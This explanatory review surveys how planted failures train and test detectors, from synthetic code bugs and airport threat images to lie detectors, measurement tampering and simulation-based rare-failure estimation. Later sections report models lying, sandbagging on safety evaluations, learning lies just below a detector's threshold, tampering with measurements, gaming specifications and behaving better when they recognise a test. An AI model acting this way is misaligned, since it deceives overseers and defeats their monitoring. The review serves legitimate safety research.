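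Coupling between mutants and real faults is stronger evidence about tests, which run the program, than about a detector that reads the code, because a mutant and a real fault can make the same test fail even when their code looks quite different.

### Bugs injected by language models

Mahmud compared planted and real bugs for reviewers that read code without running it. Each of 42 hardware designs had one version with a single altered operator (a mutant) and another with a bug that a language model had made while trying to write the design correctly. The 12 AI reviewers missed the mutant in 9 of 504 judgements (1.8%) and the real bug in 28 of 504 (5.6%). The miss rate roughly tripled, as in the earlier example, where it rose from 20% on planted faults to 60% on real ones. The exact ratio is uncertain because each set of 504 judgements covers only 42 bugs, but ten of the 12 reviewers missed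 more real bugs than mutants. Mahmud suggests this is because a mutant changes a single visible symbol, while a model's own mistake is inside code that the model generated to look right.

More elaborate planting can instead produce bugs that are harder to fix. In *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking*, Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues (2026) had a language model put bugs into correct Python programs, producing 12,629 faulty ones. All 13 models they tested were worse at fixing these bugs than those in existing benchmarks. But harder bugs are not necessarily more realistic, and how hard a bug is to fix can differ from how hard it is to detect.

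The model's instructions affect what kind of bug it produces. In *Tricky²* (2026), the prompt tells GPT-5 and a smaller OpenAI model to add exactly one bug from a fixed list of types, which limits the variety. *Tricky²* acknowledges that natural mistakes by language models would be more realistic, but describes collecting them at scale as infeasible. *BuggyMLE* (2026) rates bugs injected into machine-learning code from 1 to 5 for realism. Bugs rated 1 are overt sabotage with made-up comments to justify it, while those rated 4 or 5 resemble honest mistakes, such as returning the order of sorted items where the program needs their ranks. A detector trained on overt sabotage could learn to look for suspicious comments and miss bugs that resemble honest mistakes.

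*BugPilot* (2025) has a model add features to existing software and keeps the bugs it introduces by accident. These bugs matched the mix of types in human bugs more closely than earlier synthetic sets did. They were also harder to repair, with Claude Sonnet 4's success rate falling from 63.5% to 41.4%. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) trains a model to reverse real bug fixes, and reports that the resulting bugs are more usable and realistic than those from models told to modify or rewrite code. This approach needs a history of real fixes.

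People may find such bugs hard to tell from real ones. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 experienced Python programmers judged whether bugs were real or synthetic, and 55% of their 377 judgements were correct. They called 65% of the real bugs real, but also 55% of the synthetic ones. This difference of about 10 points is an estimated lower bound on the total variation distance between the two sets, because that distance is the largest difference in probability over all events, and "a programmer calls the bug real" is one event. The estimate has a standard error of about 5 points because there were so few judgements, and a trained classifier might find a much larger difference than these programmers noticed.

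The real bugs used for comparison are a selected sample, because maintainers overlook some bugs. *PROBE* (2026) gave AI agents old versions of software and compared their findings with the bugs that maintainers later fixed. Only about 7% of the findings matched, but a panel of language models judged most of the others to be genuine bugs. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of the agents' findings and 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes. A set of planted bugs could therefore match the maintainers' records and still include too few of the subtle logic errors that maintainers overlook.

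### Threat images in airport screening

For years, airports have planted failure examples among live, ordinary inputs through threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, bomb or knife into the scan of a passenger's bag and records whether the security officer notices it. *Towards Automatic Threat Detection* (2020) describes the usual technique, which multiplies the harmless scan by an image of the threat, and notes that the combined images can train both human screeners and machine-learning models.

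The projected images don't always look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of them from a European airport and judged that 34% contained a visible artifact or an unrealistic scenario. In some, the threat appeared to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. These problems affected 65% of projections onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% of projections onto bags. Screeners could learn to spot the artifacts without getting better at finding weapons.

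Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, compared screeners' detection of projected threats with their results in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. The data cover four years at one European airport, with 1,199,838 projections, 728 screeners and 1,184 covert tests. Screeners found the item in 79% of the covert tests, a lower rate than for projected threats. Screeners whose projection scores were one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. The projections could therefore help the airport identify weaker screeners, even though they overstated how many real items screeners would catch.

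The hit rate for projected threats also rose over the four years. The screeners may have improved, or they may have come to recognise the images, since each of the airport's two libraries held only about 1,000 images and the airport replaced as little as 10% of them a year. Buser and colleagues could not separate the two effects.

Auditors plant covert tests too, although the items are real. The odds of detection in the hardest tests were about an eighth of those in the easiest, so the 79% depends on which tests the auditors chose to run. Real attacks are too rare to show what mix of difficulties would be representative.

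## Detectors of AI misbehaviour trained on manufactured examples

Developers who want to detect deception by AI systems have few confirmed natural cases, so they make their own examples. They can't be as sure of the labels as an auditor who packs a weapon into a bag and knows that the bag should fail inspection. They can get a language model to state something false, but whether the statement is a lie depends on what the model believed, and whether it is deception depends on what the model was trying to achieve.

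### Labels that depend on belief and intent

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. A misleading answer may be only a reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice may have learned to respond to the name without trying to make Alice believe anything. Smith and colleagues compare this with a dog that whines at the door because whining has led to games in the garden. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it is probably following a habit.

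A model may also be role-playing. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent with a reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but surrounded its answer with stage directions about its posture and voice, as if writing fiction. When asked who would write prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

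In other cases the prompt may change what the model believes. When Gemini was told in a prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept claiming to be Qwen when questioned, so its false statements about itself may have been sincere.

Some researchers therefore aim to detect lies, meaning statements that the model believes to be false. Labelling a statement as a lie in this sense doesn't require knowing the model's intent, but it does require knowing what the model believed. The usual method is to ask a question neutrally, ask it again under pressure, and count a contradiction as a lie, which assumes that the pressure did not change the belief. A planted fault in a program can also be mislabelled, but a programmer can often check the label by running the program, whereas no comparable test shows what a model believed.

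### Probes trained on contrived text

Contrived examples have nevertheless produced some accurate detectors. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and flags the text if the total exceeds a threshold. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on text produced under instructions to be honest or deceptive, and on simple role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes on more realistic scenarios in which the model Llama 3.3 70B concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations.

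AUROCs on the test sets ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive ones. If 200 of 10,000 responses were deceptive, a probe with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would catch 190 of them and wrongly flag 98 others. However, the 1% rate is based on conversations unrelated to deception, and the probe might wrongly flag honest answers more often in situations that tempt a model to deceive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered the performance insufficient for a robust defence.

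*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found that the published code set the probe's threshold incorrectly. The probe scores a response by averaging over its tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. The code chose a threshold that 1% of individual token scores exceeded, when it should have used the averages for whole responses. After the correction, recall on the role-playing test's 200 deceptive responses fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction does not change AUROC, which measures how well the probe ranks responses and does not depend on the threshold.

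The result is still good evidence that a probe trained on contrived text can learn something that carries over to richer scenarios. It is weaker evidence about deception outside role-play, because the training and test examples may both involve role-play. In the insider-trading test, for example, the model is prompted to act as a trading bot called Alpha.

### CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI used planted bugs to train CriticGPT, a language model that critiques code. Contractors added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT and described each one as if they had caught it in code review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, which was easier because they knew what the critiques should have found. A reward model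 learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse on both kinds of bug, so training on planted bugs also helped with natural errors.

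Reviewers had already caught the natural bugs in this test, so the results provide little evidence about errors that reviewers overlook. The critics also reported more trivial or imaginary problems than people did. But a critique, unlike a probe's score, points to a particular piece of code, so a reviewer can check the claim.

McAleese and colleagues acknowledged that planted bugs differ considerably from the errors models make naturally, and suggested training models to insert more realistic bugs, which *SWE-at-Scale* later did.

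### Lies of an unfamiliar type

The main evidence against detectors trained on manufactured lies comes from tests on types of lie left out of training. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a project with researchers from Anthropic, used about 200,000 labelled examples collected from eight model families in 12 settings. In some settings, models denied abilities they had or gave up correct answers to agree with a user. In another, the prompt taught models to choose answers marked with a star, and they then justified wrong starred answers without mentioning the star.

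Hopkins and colleagues looked for contradictions between neutral and pressured answers, then had GPT-5 review the candidates with access to the correct answers. This review changed about a quarter of the labels. They trained versions of Gemma 3 to judge whether a transcript contained a lie, using half the lie types and about 5,000 examples per subset of the data.

Training raised the detectors' AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data, but it reached only 0.70–0.75 on other types. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples. Training on more types of lie did not improve results on new types. Detectors trained on false claims of being unable to draw pictures with text characters also worked on deliberately bad chess moves, but detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play.

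Larger models often did better with no training. Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98–0.99 with simple prompts. Some of this performance may reflect agreement between two language models, since GPT-5 assigned the labels. In a check on at most ten examples from each category, GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator 60% to 100% of the time.

Liars' Bench, a 2025 dataset by Kretschmar and colleagues, had already raised doubts about whether detectors generalise. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes lie types including a model claiming not to know the answer to a question from a user with harmful intentions, and a model picking a wrong answer for such a user. Cooney and colleagues report that two established kinds of detector did little better than chance in many of the dataset's settings.

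Wrong labels may explain some of these failures. Cooney and colleagues checked the labels in the wrong-answer setting using a model without safety refusals. Its classifications differed from 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" ones. If all of those labels are wrong, a perfect detector would flag 66% of the answers labelled as lies and pass 87% of those labelled as honest. Its balanced accuracy, the average of these two rates, would be 76.5%, where 50% is chance.

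*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of misbehaviour. It pairs each of 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with a harmless response to the same task. The misbehaviour includes safety violations, answers swayed by misleading cues, and specification gaming, where a model exploits a loophole in the task instead of doing what its designers intended. Among the 22 language models tested as monitors, those that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms.

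Yang and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model on 153,581 examples. The trained model detected safety violations better, but it missed 70% of specification gaming, up from 49%, in a category they describe as unseen in training. False alarms fell overall, so the increase in misses may partly reflect a higher threshold for flagging any response. AUROC would help distinguish this from a reduced ability to tell specification gaming from acceptable responses.

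Training on insecure code alone gave a clearer trade-off. The monitor went from missing 59% of insecure code to missing none, with false alarms on 3% of sound code, but it then missed 86% of specification gaming in code. Testing it only on more insecure code would not have revealed this weakness.

### Why detectors fail to generalise

Hopkins and colleagues suspect that their detectors learned the surface form of each setting. A denial of ability looks much the same whether the task is drawing or chess, which would explain why detection carried over between them. A fair test would pair true and false denials with the same wording. A detector that could separate such pairs in a new setting would have to be using more than surface form.

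Wrong labels could produce the same pattern, but random errors would do so only if they were much more common in the held-out types. If a share η of labels in each class is wrong at random, and there are equal numbers of lies and honest answers, a perfect detector has a measured AUROC of 1 − η. The 0.95 on trained types therefore limits random errors there to about 5%, while bringing a perfect detector down to 0.75 would take 25%. Systematic errors are harder to rule out. If the labels count all role-play as lying, for example, a detector can score well by recognising role-play and then fail elsewhere.

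Cooney and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by training models whose written reasoning showed what they believed. One model believed the user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. On unfamiliar questions where gender mattered, the two versions of these models acted on the belief in 60% and 78% of cases on average.

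The table compares three detectors on lies induced by a prompt and on lies by the 13 trained models. The thresholds were again set using ordinary chat.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
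| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe still ranked the trained models' lies fairly well, so a poorly placed threshold explains part of its failure. Correcting the threshold would require labelled lies of the new kind. A language model that read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

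A further experiment used an ordinary model that was given the secret about the user's gender in a prompt instead of being trained on it. The first probe still performed at chance, so the behaviour alone was enough to make it fail. The "did you lie?" probe reached 0.85, which suggests that training caused its lower score on the trained models. Wrong labels are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, if the written reasoning reflects what the models believe.

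A model may also lack access to the reasons for its own answers, so when it justifies choosing a starred answer, it may have no information about the star's influence. Training it to answer "did you lie?" would then require information it doesn't have. Consistent with this, models detected lies better when the question was about another AI's transcript, but they might also have done better because the new wording meant they no longer had to stay in character. Researchers could look for the star's influence in the activations while the model writes its justification. If they found it, the information would be present and the detector would be failing to use it.

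Finally, lies may not all share a single internal feature. Smith and colleagues point out that reflexive and strategic deception may have little in common inside a model. Researchers could test this by altering the feature that a probe uses for one type of lie and checking whether other types change too. If they do, the types share a mechanism, and better training examples might yield a detector that tracks it. If each type changes only when its own feature is altered, developers would need examples of every type that matters.

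### Measurement tampering

Checks on the outcome of a task can provide labels without asking what a model believes, but a capable system might interfere with the checks. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four text datasets for studying this. The simplest uses a program version of ARC's diamond in a vault. Each example is code that acts on a vault, and three measurements check its contents for shine, hardness and the word "Diamond". The code can swap the diamond for an equally hard rock and replace the functions that report the other two properties, so that all three checks still pass.

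The training data include 5,000 trusted examples, built from simple actions that cannot tamper with the measurements, so every measurement is correct. Another 20,000 examples, which are untrusted, use a wider range of actions. The developer has their measurements but doesn't know whether the diamond is there. All three checks pass in half of the untrusted examples, but in a fifth of those the diamond is missing. The task is to separate these fake passes from the genuine ones. Training a model only to predict the measurements does not reward it for telling them apart, since the measurements are identical in both cases.

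The most successful method uses failed tampering to train a detector for successful tampering. In 15% of the untrusted examples the measurements disagree, which is evidence of interference. The developer trains a probe to separate these 3,000 examples from the trusted ones, then uses it to look for tampering where every check passed. If some rule can separate failed from successful tampering, the coverage ratio is zero, and the method works only if both leave similar traces in the activations.

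This method did best on most of the datasets but worse than the simplest alternatives on one. On most, it also fell well short of a detector trained with the true labels. The vault task was easy with those labels, so the information needed for detection was available, and the difficulty was finding it without the right examples. Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into the datasets, so the results don't show whether detectors would catch tampering that a model learned through training.

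### Lie detectors as a training signal

A developer might also use a detector to train a more honest model. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) of the research organisation FAR.AI studied SOLiD, a method in which a detector helps to label the training data. They created a dataset of 65,000 prompts, each with a truthful response and a deceptive one. A linear probe flags suspicious responses for an expensive reviewer who recognises lies, and a cheap reviewer who is easily misled labels the rest.

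They simulated the reviewers with a reward of 1 for a truthful response, 2 for an undetected lie and −1 for a detected one. Under their formula, an undetected lie beats the truth in e²/(e² + e), or 73%, of comparisons, and a detected lie wins 12%. If the detector's recall is t, lies win a share

0.73 − 0.61t

of comparisons. Truth therefore wins on average once recall exceeds about 38%.

That was far from enough to produce honest models. When the detector's recall was below about 75%, reinforcement learning produced models that lied in over 85% of responses. This training generates several responses to each prompt and reinforces the ones with the highest reward, so it can find the lies that the detector misses. At 57% recall, 93% of responses were lies, nearly all with scores just low enough to escape detection. At 95% recall, only 8% were lies. A different algorithm, which learned from fixed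 pairs of responses, held the rate of lying below 25% at realistic levels of recall because it had less opportunity to explore.

A penalty for moving too far from the original model also helped. Cundy and Gleave found that when the detector had about 70% recall, weakening this penalty led to an undetected lie rate of roughly 90%. The penalty mattered much less at 90% recall. The code-review team's error formula assumes that the detector does not affect which failures occur. In Cundy and Gleave's setup, training moves the model towards lies that the detector misses, so recall measured before training can overstate recall afterwards.

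*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on larger models while limiting how much training could change each one. With a detector at 99% recall, undetected lies fell from 34% of responses in a 1-billion-parameter model to 14% in a 405-billion-parameter model. Rejecting every flagged response worked about as well as sending it to an expensive reviewer.

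The method was much less practical when the detector was trained on a different dataset from the one it was tested on. With thresholds set to catch 90% of lies, Hollinsworth and colleagues found that a detector trained on the same dataset flagged 0.3% of honest Llama responses, while detectors trained on two other datasets flagged 3.7% and 14%. For Qwen models, the rate rose from 1.9% to between 43% and 67% when the detector was trained on MASK. These comparisons used the test data to set the thresholds, which a developer could not do without labelled lies from that data.

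Training a detector on text from other models caused a similar problem. At high recall, the detector flagged more than half of an 8-billion-parameter model's truthful responses. Training it on the model's own truthful and deceptive responses fixed this. Hollinsworth and colleagues could produce these examples because each lie contradicts something in the conversation, so another language model could verify the labels. That check would not work for a lie about something only the model knows.

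## Producing failures in simulation

A simulator can label a system's behaviour without information about what the system believed. A driving simulator stores the position and shape of every vehicle, so it can report a crash when two shapes overlap. A simulated computer network can compare a server's files before and after an AI agent has had access to them. The code-review team could run each change on a simulated payment system and check whether the accounts still balance, though this would reveal only the faults that the simulated payments trigger.

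A record of real events rarely contains this much information. A car's cameras may not show whether it brushed a cyclist, and an agent that damages a server may also edit the logs. In the earlier notation, where G(b, r) builds an example from a label and some random choices, the simulator's state plays much the same role as r. But a simulator computes the label after the run ends, while someone who plants a failure chooses the label first. The overseer can therefore get a label for any situation it can simulate, but it cannot use the simulator to label a real record.

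Judging real records takes a lot of work, even when the failures are serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed some. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. However, Claude could misjudge a transcript, a kind of error that checking a simulator's stored state avoids.

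However, the simulator's label is only correct for the simulated world. If the simulated brakes work better than real ones, a run can count as safe even though a real car would have crashed.

### Estimating a rare failure rate

Suppose a system fails once in a million runs, and the simulator draws each run independently from the situations that occur in deployment. If p is the failure rate and n the number of runs, the share of runs that fail estimates p with a relative error of

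√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np).

A relative error of 10% requires np = 100, or 100 million runs. At ten seconds each, they would take one computer about 32 years. A million runs would have a 37% chance of producing no failures.

Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing runs from a different distribution, Q, under which failures are common, and then correcting for the change. Let P(x) be the probability of run x in deployment and Q(x) its probability under the new distribution. The failure rate is the sum of P(x) over all failing runs, and multiplying and dividing by Q(x) gives

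p = Σ Q(x) × P(x)/Q(x), summed over failing runs.

This is the average, under Q, of a score that equals the weight P(x)/Q(x) if the run fails and zero if it doesn't. The overseer adds up the weights of the failures and divides by the total number of runs. This estimate is correct on average as long as Q can produce every failure that can occur in deployment.

Suppose half the runs from Q fail and all the failures have the same weight. That weight must be two in a million, because half of it has to equal p. In 100 runs, the number of failures is typically within about 5 of 50, which is a relative error of 10%. It would take 100 million ordinary runs to get the same relative error.

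The ideal Q is the distribution of real failures, which Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues (2025) call the failure distribution in *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook on testing automated systems. With this Q, every run would fail and every weight would equal p, so a single run would give p exactly. Calculating that weight requires already knowing p, but a sampler close to the failure distribution can still save most of the computation.

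### When the sampler misses a kind of failure

Suppose half of a car's crashes happen when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, and half when low sun blinds its camera. Each kind occurs once in two million runs. Half of the sampler's runs end in a crash, but all of those crashes involve pedestrians. Each crash then has a weight of one in a million, and the estimate is about 0.5 in a million, half the true rate. After 100 runs the apparent relative error is 10%, and further runs reduce it without correcting the estimate.

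A standard check is to average the weights of all runs, including those that did not fail. The average should be close to 1, because it measures how much of the deployment distribution the sampler covers. Here it would approach 0.9999995, which no realistic number of runs could distinguish from 1.

A sampler that very rarely produces the missing kind of crash is hardly better. If one run in 10,000 is a crash caused by low sun, the estimate is correct on average, but 99% of batches of 100 runs contain no such crash and still give an estimate of half the true rate. Each of these crashes has a weight of 0.005, so a batch that contains one gives an estimate of about 50 in a million, or 50 times the true rate. Low sun causes half of real crashes but only 0.02% of sampled ones, so the coverage ratio r is at most 0.0004.

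The overseer could draw a tenth of its runs from ordinary driving, so no weight could exceed 10. This would prevent the occasional huge overestimate but do little to find the missing crashes, since the ordinary runs would add only one crash from low sun in every 20 million runs.

The weights also depend on P, the overseer's model of deployment. If pedestrians step out ten times as often on real roads as in the model, their estimated contribution to the failure rate is ten times too low, and nothing in the simulator would reveal the mistake.

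### Adaptive stress testing

An overseer needs some failures before it can build a good sampler, and random runs may take too long to produce any. Adaptive stress testing, which Kochenderfer and others developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, searches for a likely sequence of events that ends in failure. In the driving example, it works as follows.

1. The overseer lists the disturbances that can occur at each time step, such as a sensor error or a pedestrian's change of direction, and gives each one a probability.
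2. The car's software drives as usual, while a search algorithm chooses the disturbances.
3. After each choice, the simulator advances by one step. The algorithm receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability as its reward, so unlikely disturbances cost it more.
4. If the run ends without a crash, the algorithm pays a penalty that increases with the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian.
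5. The algorithm runs the simulation again, using what it has learned about which choices score well. It may use reinforcement learning, or a tree search that explores the most promising sequences further.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out with probability 0.01 and the sensor misses an object with probability 0.1 at each step. A crash happens if a pedestrian steps out and the sensor then misses twice, or if a pedestrian is already in the road and the sensor misses five times in a row. The first sequence has probability 0.0001 and a total reward of −9.2, and the second has probability 0.00001 and a total reward of −11.5. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the algorithm, which maximizes total reward, selects the more likely crash.

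The penalty in step 4 guides the search before it has found any crash, because a near miss scores better than an uneventful drive. It is less useful for failures that give no warning. For example, if the car's software freezes at one particular clock reading, runs at nearby readings look normal.

Stress testing finds likely failures but does not estimate how often they occur. It may also return many versions of the same crash, since a small change to the best sequence usually scores almost as well. This may not matter to an engineer who wants to fix the worst problem, but the results would provide little variety for training a detector.

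### Learning to sample failures

A sampler that approximates the failure distribution should produce each kind of failure about as often as it really occurs. One method starts from a known crash and repeatedly makes a small change and reruns the simulator. If the new run also crashes, the method moves to it with a probability that depends on how likely the two runs are. This works well within one kind of crash, but small changes may never lead from a crash involving a pedestrian behind a van to one involving a camera blinded by the sun, because the runs in between are safe.

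The cross-entropy method instead trains a generator, which can be a simple probability distribution or a neural network.

1. Draw 1,000 runs from the generator, which starts as a copy of ordinary driving.
2. Keep the 100 runs that came closest to a crash.
3. Refit the generator to those runs, weighting each by P(x)/Q(x) so that the generator favours the ones most likely in deployment.
4. Repeat until a good share of the runs crash.
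5. Stop training, draw fresh runs and estimate the failure rate by importance sampling.

The generator can end up missing a kind of failure. If the first 1,000 runs include many near misses with pedestrians and none involving low sun, step 3 makes pedestrians more common and low sun rarer. A simple distribution with a single peak could not represent both kinds of failure even if both appeared in the runs. A neural network could, but it still has to learn from runs that earlier versions of the generator produced.

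*Algorithms for Validation* also covers multilevel splitting, which does not need a generator. It divides the path to failure into stages, such as passing within 10 metres of a pedestrian, then within 5. At each stage, it continues from the runs that got that far and measures the share that reach the next. If there are six stages and a tenth of the runs pass each one, the failure rate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. If the errors at different stages are independent, a 10% relative error requires about 5,400 runs per stage, or 32,400 in total. The method only finds failures that pass through these stages, so a software freeze with no near miss would again go undetected.

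Researchers have begun to apply the same ideas to language models. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann (2025) described "investigator agents" that the research group Transluce trains to find situations where a model misbehaves. One agent wrote a message from an anxious, depressed user, and the model Qwen told the user to carve a letter into their own skin. Replies like this are so rare that an agent in training hardly ever gets a reward. Transluce therefore has a second model propose replies and uses them to calculate a lower bound on the target model's tendency to misbehave, which gives the agent a smoother reward.

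This kind of bound is possible because a language model assigns a probability to any text, including text it has not written. If the target model would write each of 1,000 different harmful replies with probability one in a billion, its rate of harmful replies in that situation is at least one in a million. At that rate, a thousand ordinary samples would almost certainly contain no harmful replies. The true rate may be higher because the second model may not have proposed every harmful reply.

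Schwettmann noted that the agents learn which situations trigger a behaviour but not how likely those situations are in the real world. In importance sampling terms, they provide the proposal distribution Q but not the target distribution P. Transluce suggests measuring behaviour on real user data, where it is available, or building realistic simulations of users.

### Evidence from driving

Weights become harder to manage in a long run, because the run's weight is the product of the weights at every step. If a sampler doubles the probability of an event that happens at each of 20 steps, the run's weight is about one in a million, even if most of those events had nothing to do with the crash. Feng and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* by training simulated vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres around the car they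 were testing, and removing from the training data the moments when no crash was possible.

They reported that this made testing between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster. A test that needs 100 million ordinary runs would then need between 1,000 and 100,000. They also tested a real automated vehicle on physical tracks, using augmented reality to surround it with simulated traffic, so they did not have to simulate the vehicle's own mechanics. The method reaches a given precision with less driving, but it does not make the underlying model of other drivers more accurate.

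More recent simulators use learned world models, which are neural networks trained on recordings to generate what happens next in a scene. GAIA-2, which the British company Wayve released in 2025, generates video from several cameras and lets the user specify the car's movements, the positions of other road users and the weather. Waymo's 2026 world model builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and generates both camera images and lidar, the laser measurements that many self-driving cars use to judge distance.

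World models can produce scenes that would take a lot of work to program by hand, but their labels are less certain. A conventional simulator stores the cyclist's position and draws the picture from it, so the position is known. A world model asked for a cyclist two metres away may generate one who is one metre away. To find out, the overseer has to detect the cyclist in the generated images, which is the kind of judgement that the simulator's stored state was supposed to make unnecessary.

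*Sim2Val* (Luo et al., 2025) runs the same tests in simulation and reality, measures how well the results agree, and uses the simulated results to reduce random variation in the real-world estimate. If the real runs happen to include unusually hard situations, the simulated results for those situations will also be worse than the simulated average over many others, so the overseer can adjust the real-world estimate accordingly. If the correlation between the paired results is ρ, the best adjustment multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², so the simulator helps only when the results are correlated. With ρ = 0.9 and enough additional simulated runs, 19 paired runs are as precise as 100 real runs alone.

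This only works if someone can measure the outcome of the real runs. It suits quantities that can be measured in every run, such as the closest distance to another vehicle. A crash that happens once in a million runs would almost certainly not appear in a few hundred paired runs, so agreement on ordinary driving is little evidence that the simulator gets the rare crashes right.

### Systems that recognise a test

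When a self-driving car behaves differently in simulation than on the road, the usual explanation is an inaccuracy in the simulator. A language model can also detect that it is being tested and change its behavior in response.

A model's failure rates in tests and in real use can differ by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions of inputs, and the same kind of bound applied to recall on generated and real faults. If the model behaves randomly, the bound holds for its average chance of failure. Suppose 90% of real tasks and 3% of test tasks involve a genuine customer's order number, so the distance is at least 0.87. A model that always misbehaved on tasks with such a number, and only on those, would fail in 3% of tests and 90% of real tasks.

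A small distance provides little reassurance about rare failures. If the distance is 0.001, a system that fails once in a million tests could fail about 1,000 times in a million real uses.

The model also has to be able to use the difference between test inputs and real ones. If it fails more often in real use than in tests, its failures distinguish the two to some extent. The gap between its failure rates therefore cannot exceed the gap between the rates at which the best classifier it could run would flag real inputs and test inputs. The model cannot act on a hidden difference that it cannot compute, such as the one between the encrypted 0s and 1s in the earlier example.

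This is why researchers want to know how well models recognise tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), presents evidence that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. In one test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, gives the same figure.

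The 96% is a hit rate, because it covers only tests. To know how well the model can distinguish tests from real use, we also need the false-alarm rate, which is how often it has the same suspicion in real tasks. If that rate were also 96%, the suspicion would carry no information. If it were 2%, the difference would be 94 percentage points, and the total variation distance would have to be at least 0.94.

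Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) note in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that some models say they are in a simulation even in deployment, so the false-alarm rate is not zero for every model. A model could also consider whether it is in a test without concluding that it is. If it always considered this and always reached the right answer, it would raise the possibility equally often in tests and in deployment, even though it could tell them apart perfectly. A model could also recognise a test without writing anything about it.

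### From recognition to behaviour

Even a model that recognizes every test causes no gap if it behaves the same way regardless. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this evaluation invariance and argues that Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos 5.2 gives little information about it. In that assessment, an investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts from Anthropic's audits. In 43% of them, the model's awareness of being tested appeared to affect a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The figures do not show whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

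A more direct approach is to change what the model is told about the test and see whether its behaviour changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Both models could read the line, so a difference in their ability to tell the two versions of the task apart does not explain the gap. The result is tentative, since it comes from a single task and a few days' work.

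Hsu and Arnesen (2026), at OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in comparable real tasks, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. However, telling it the evaluation's correct objective changed its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong objective changed the rate in the other direction. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective.

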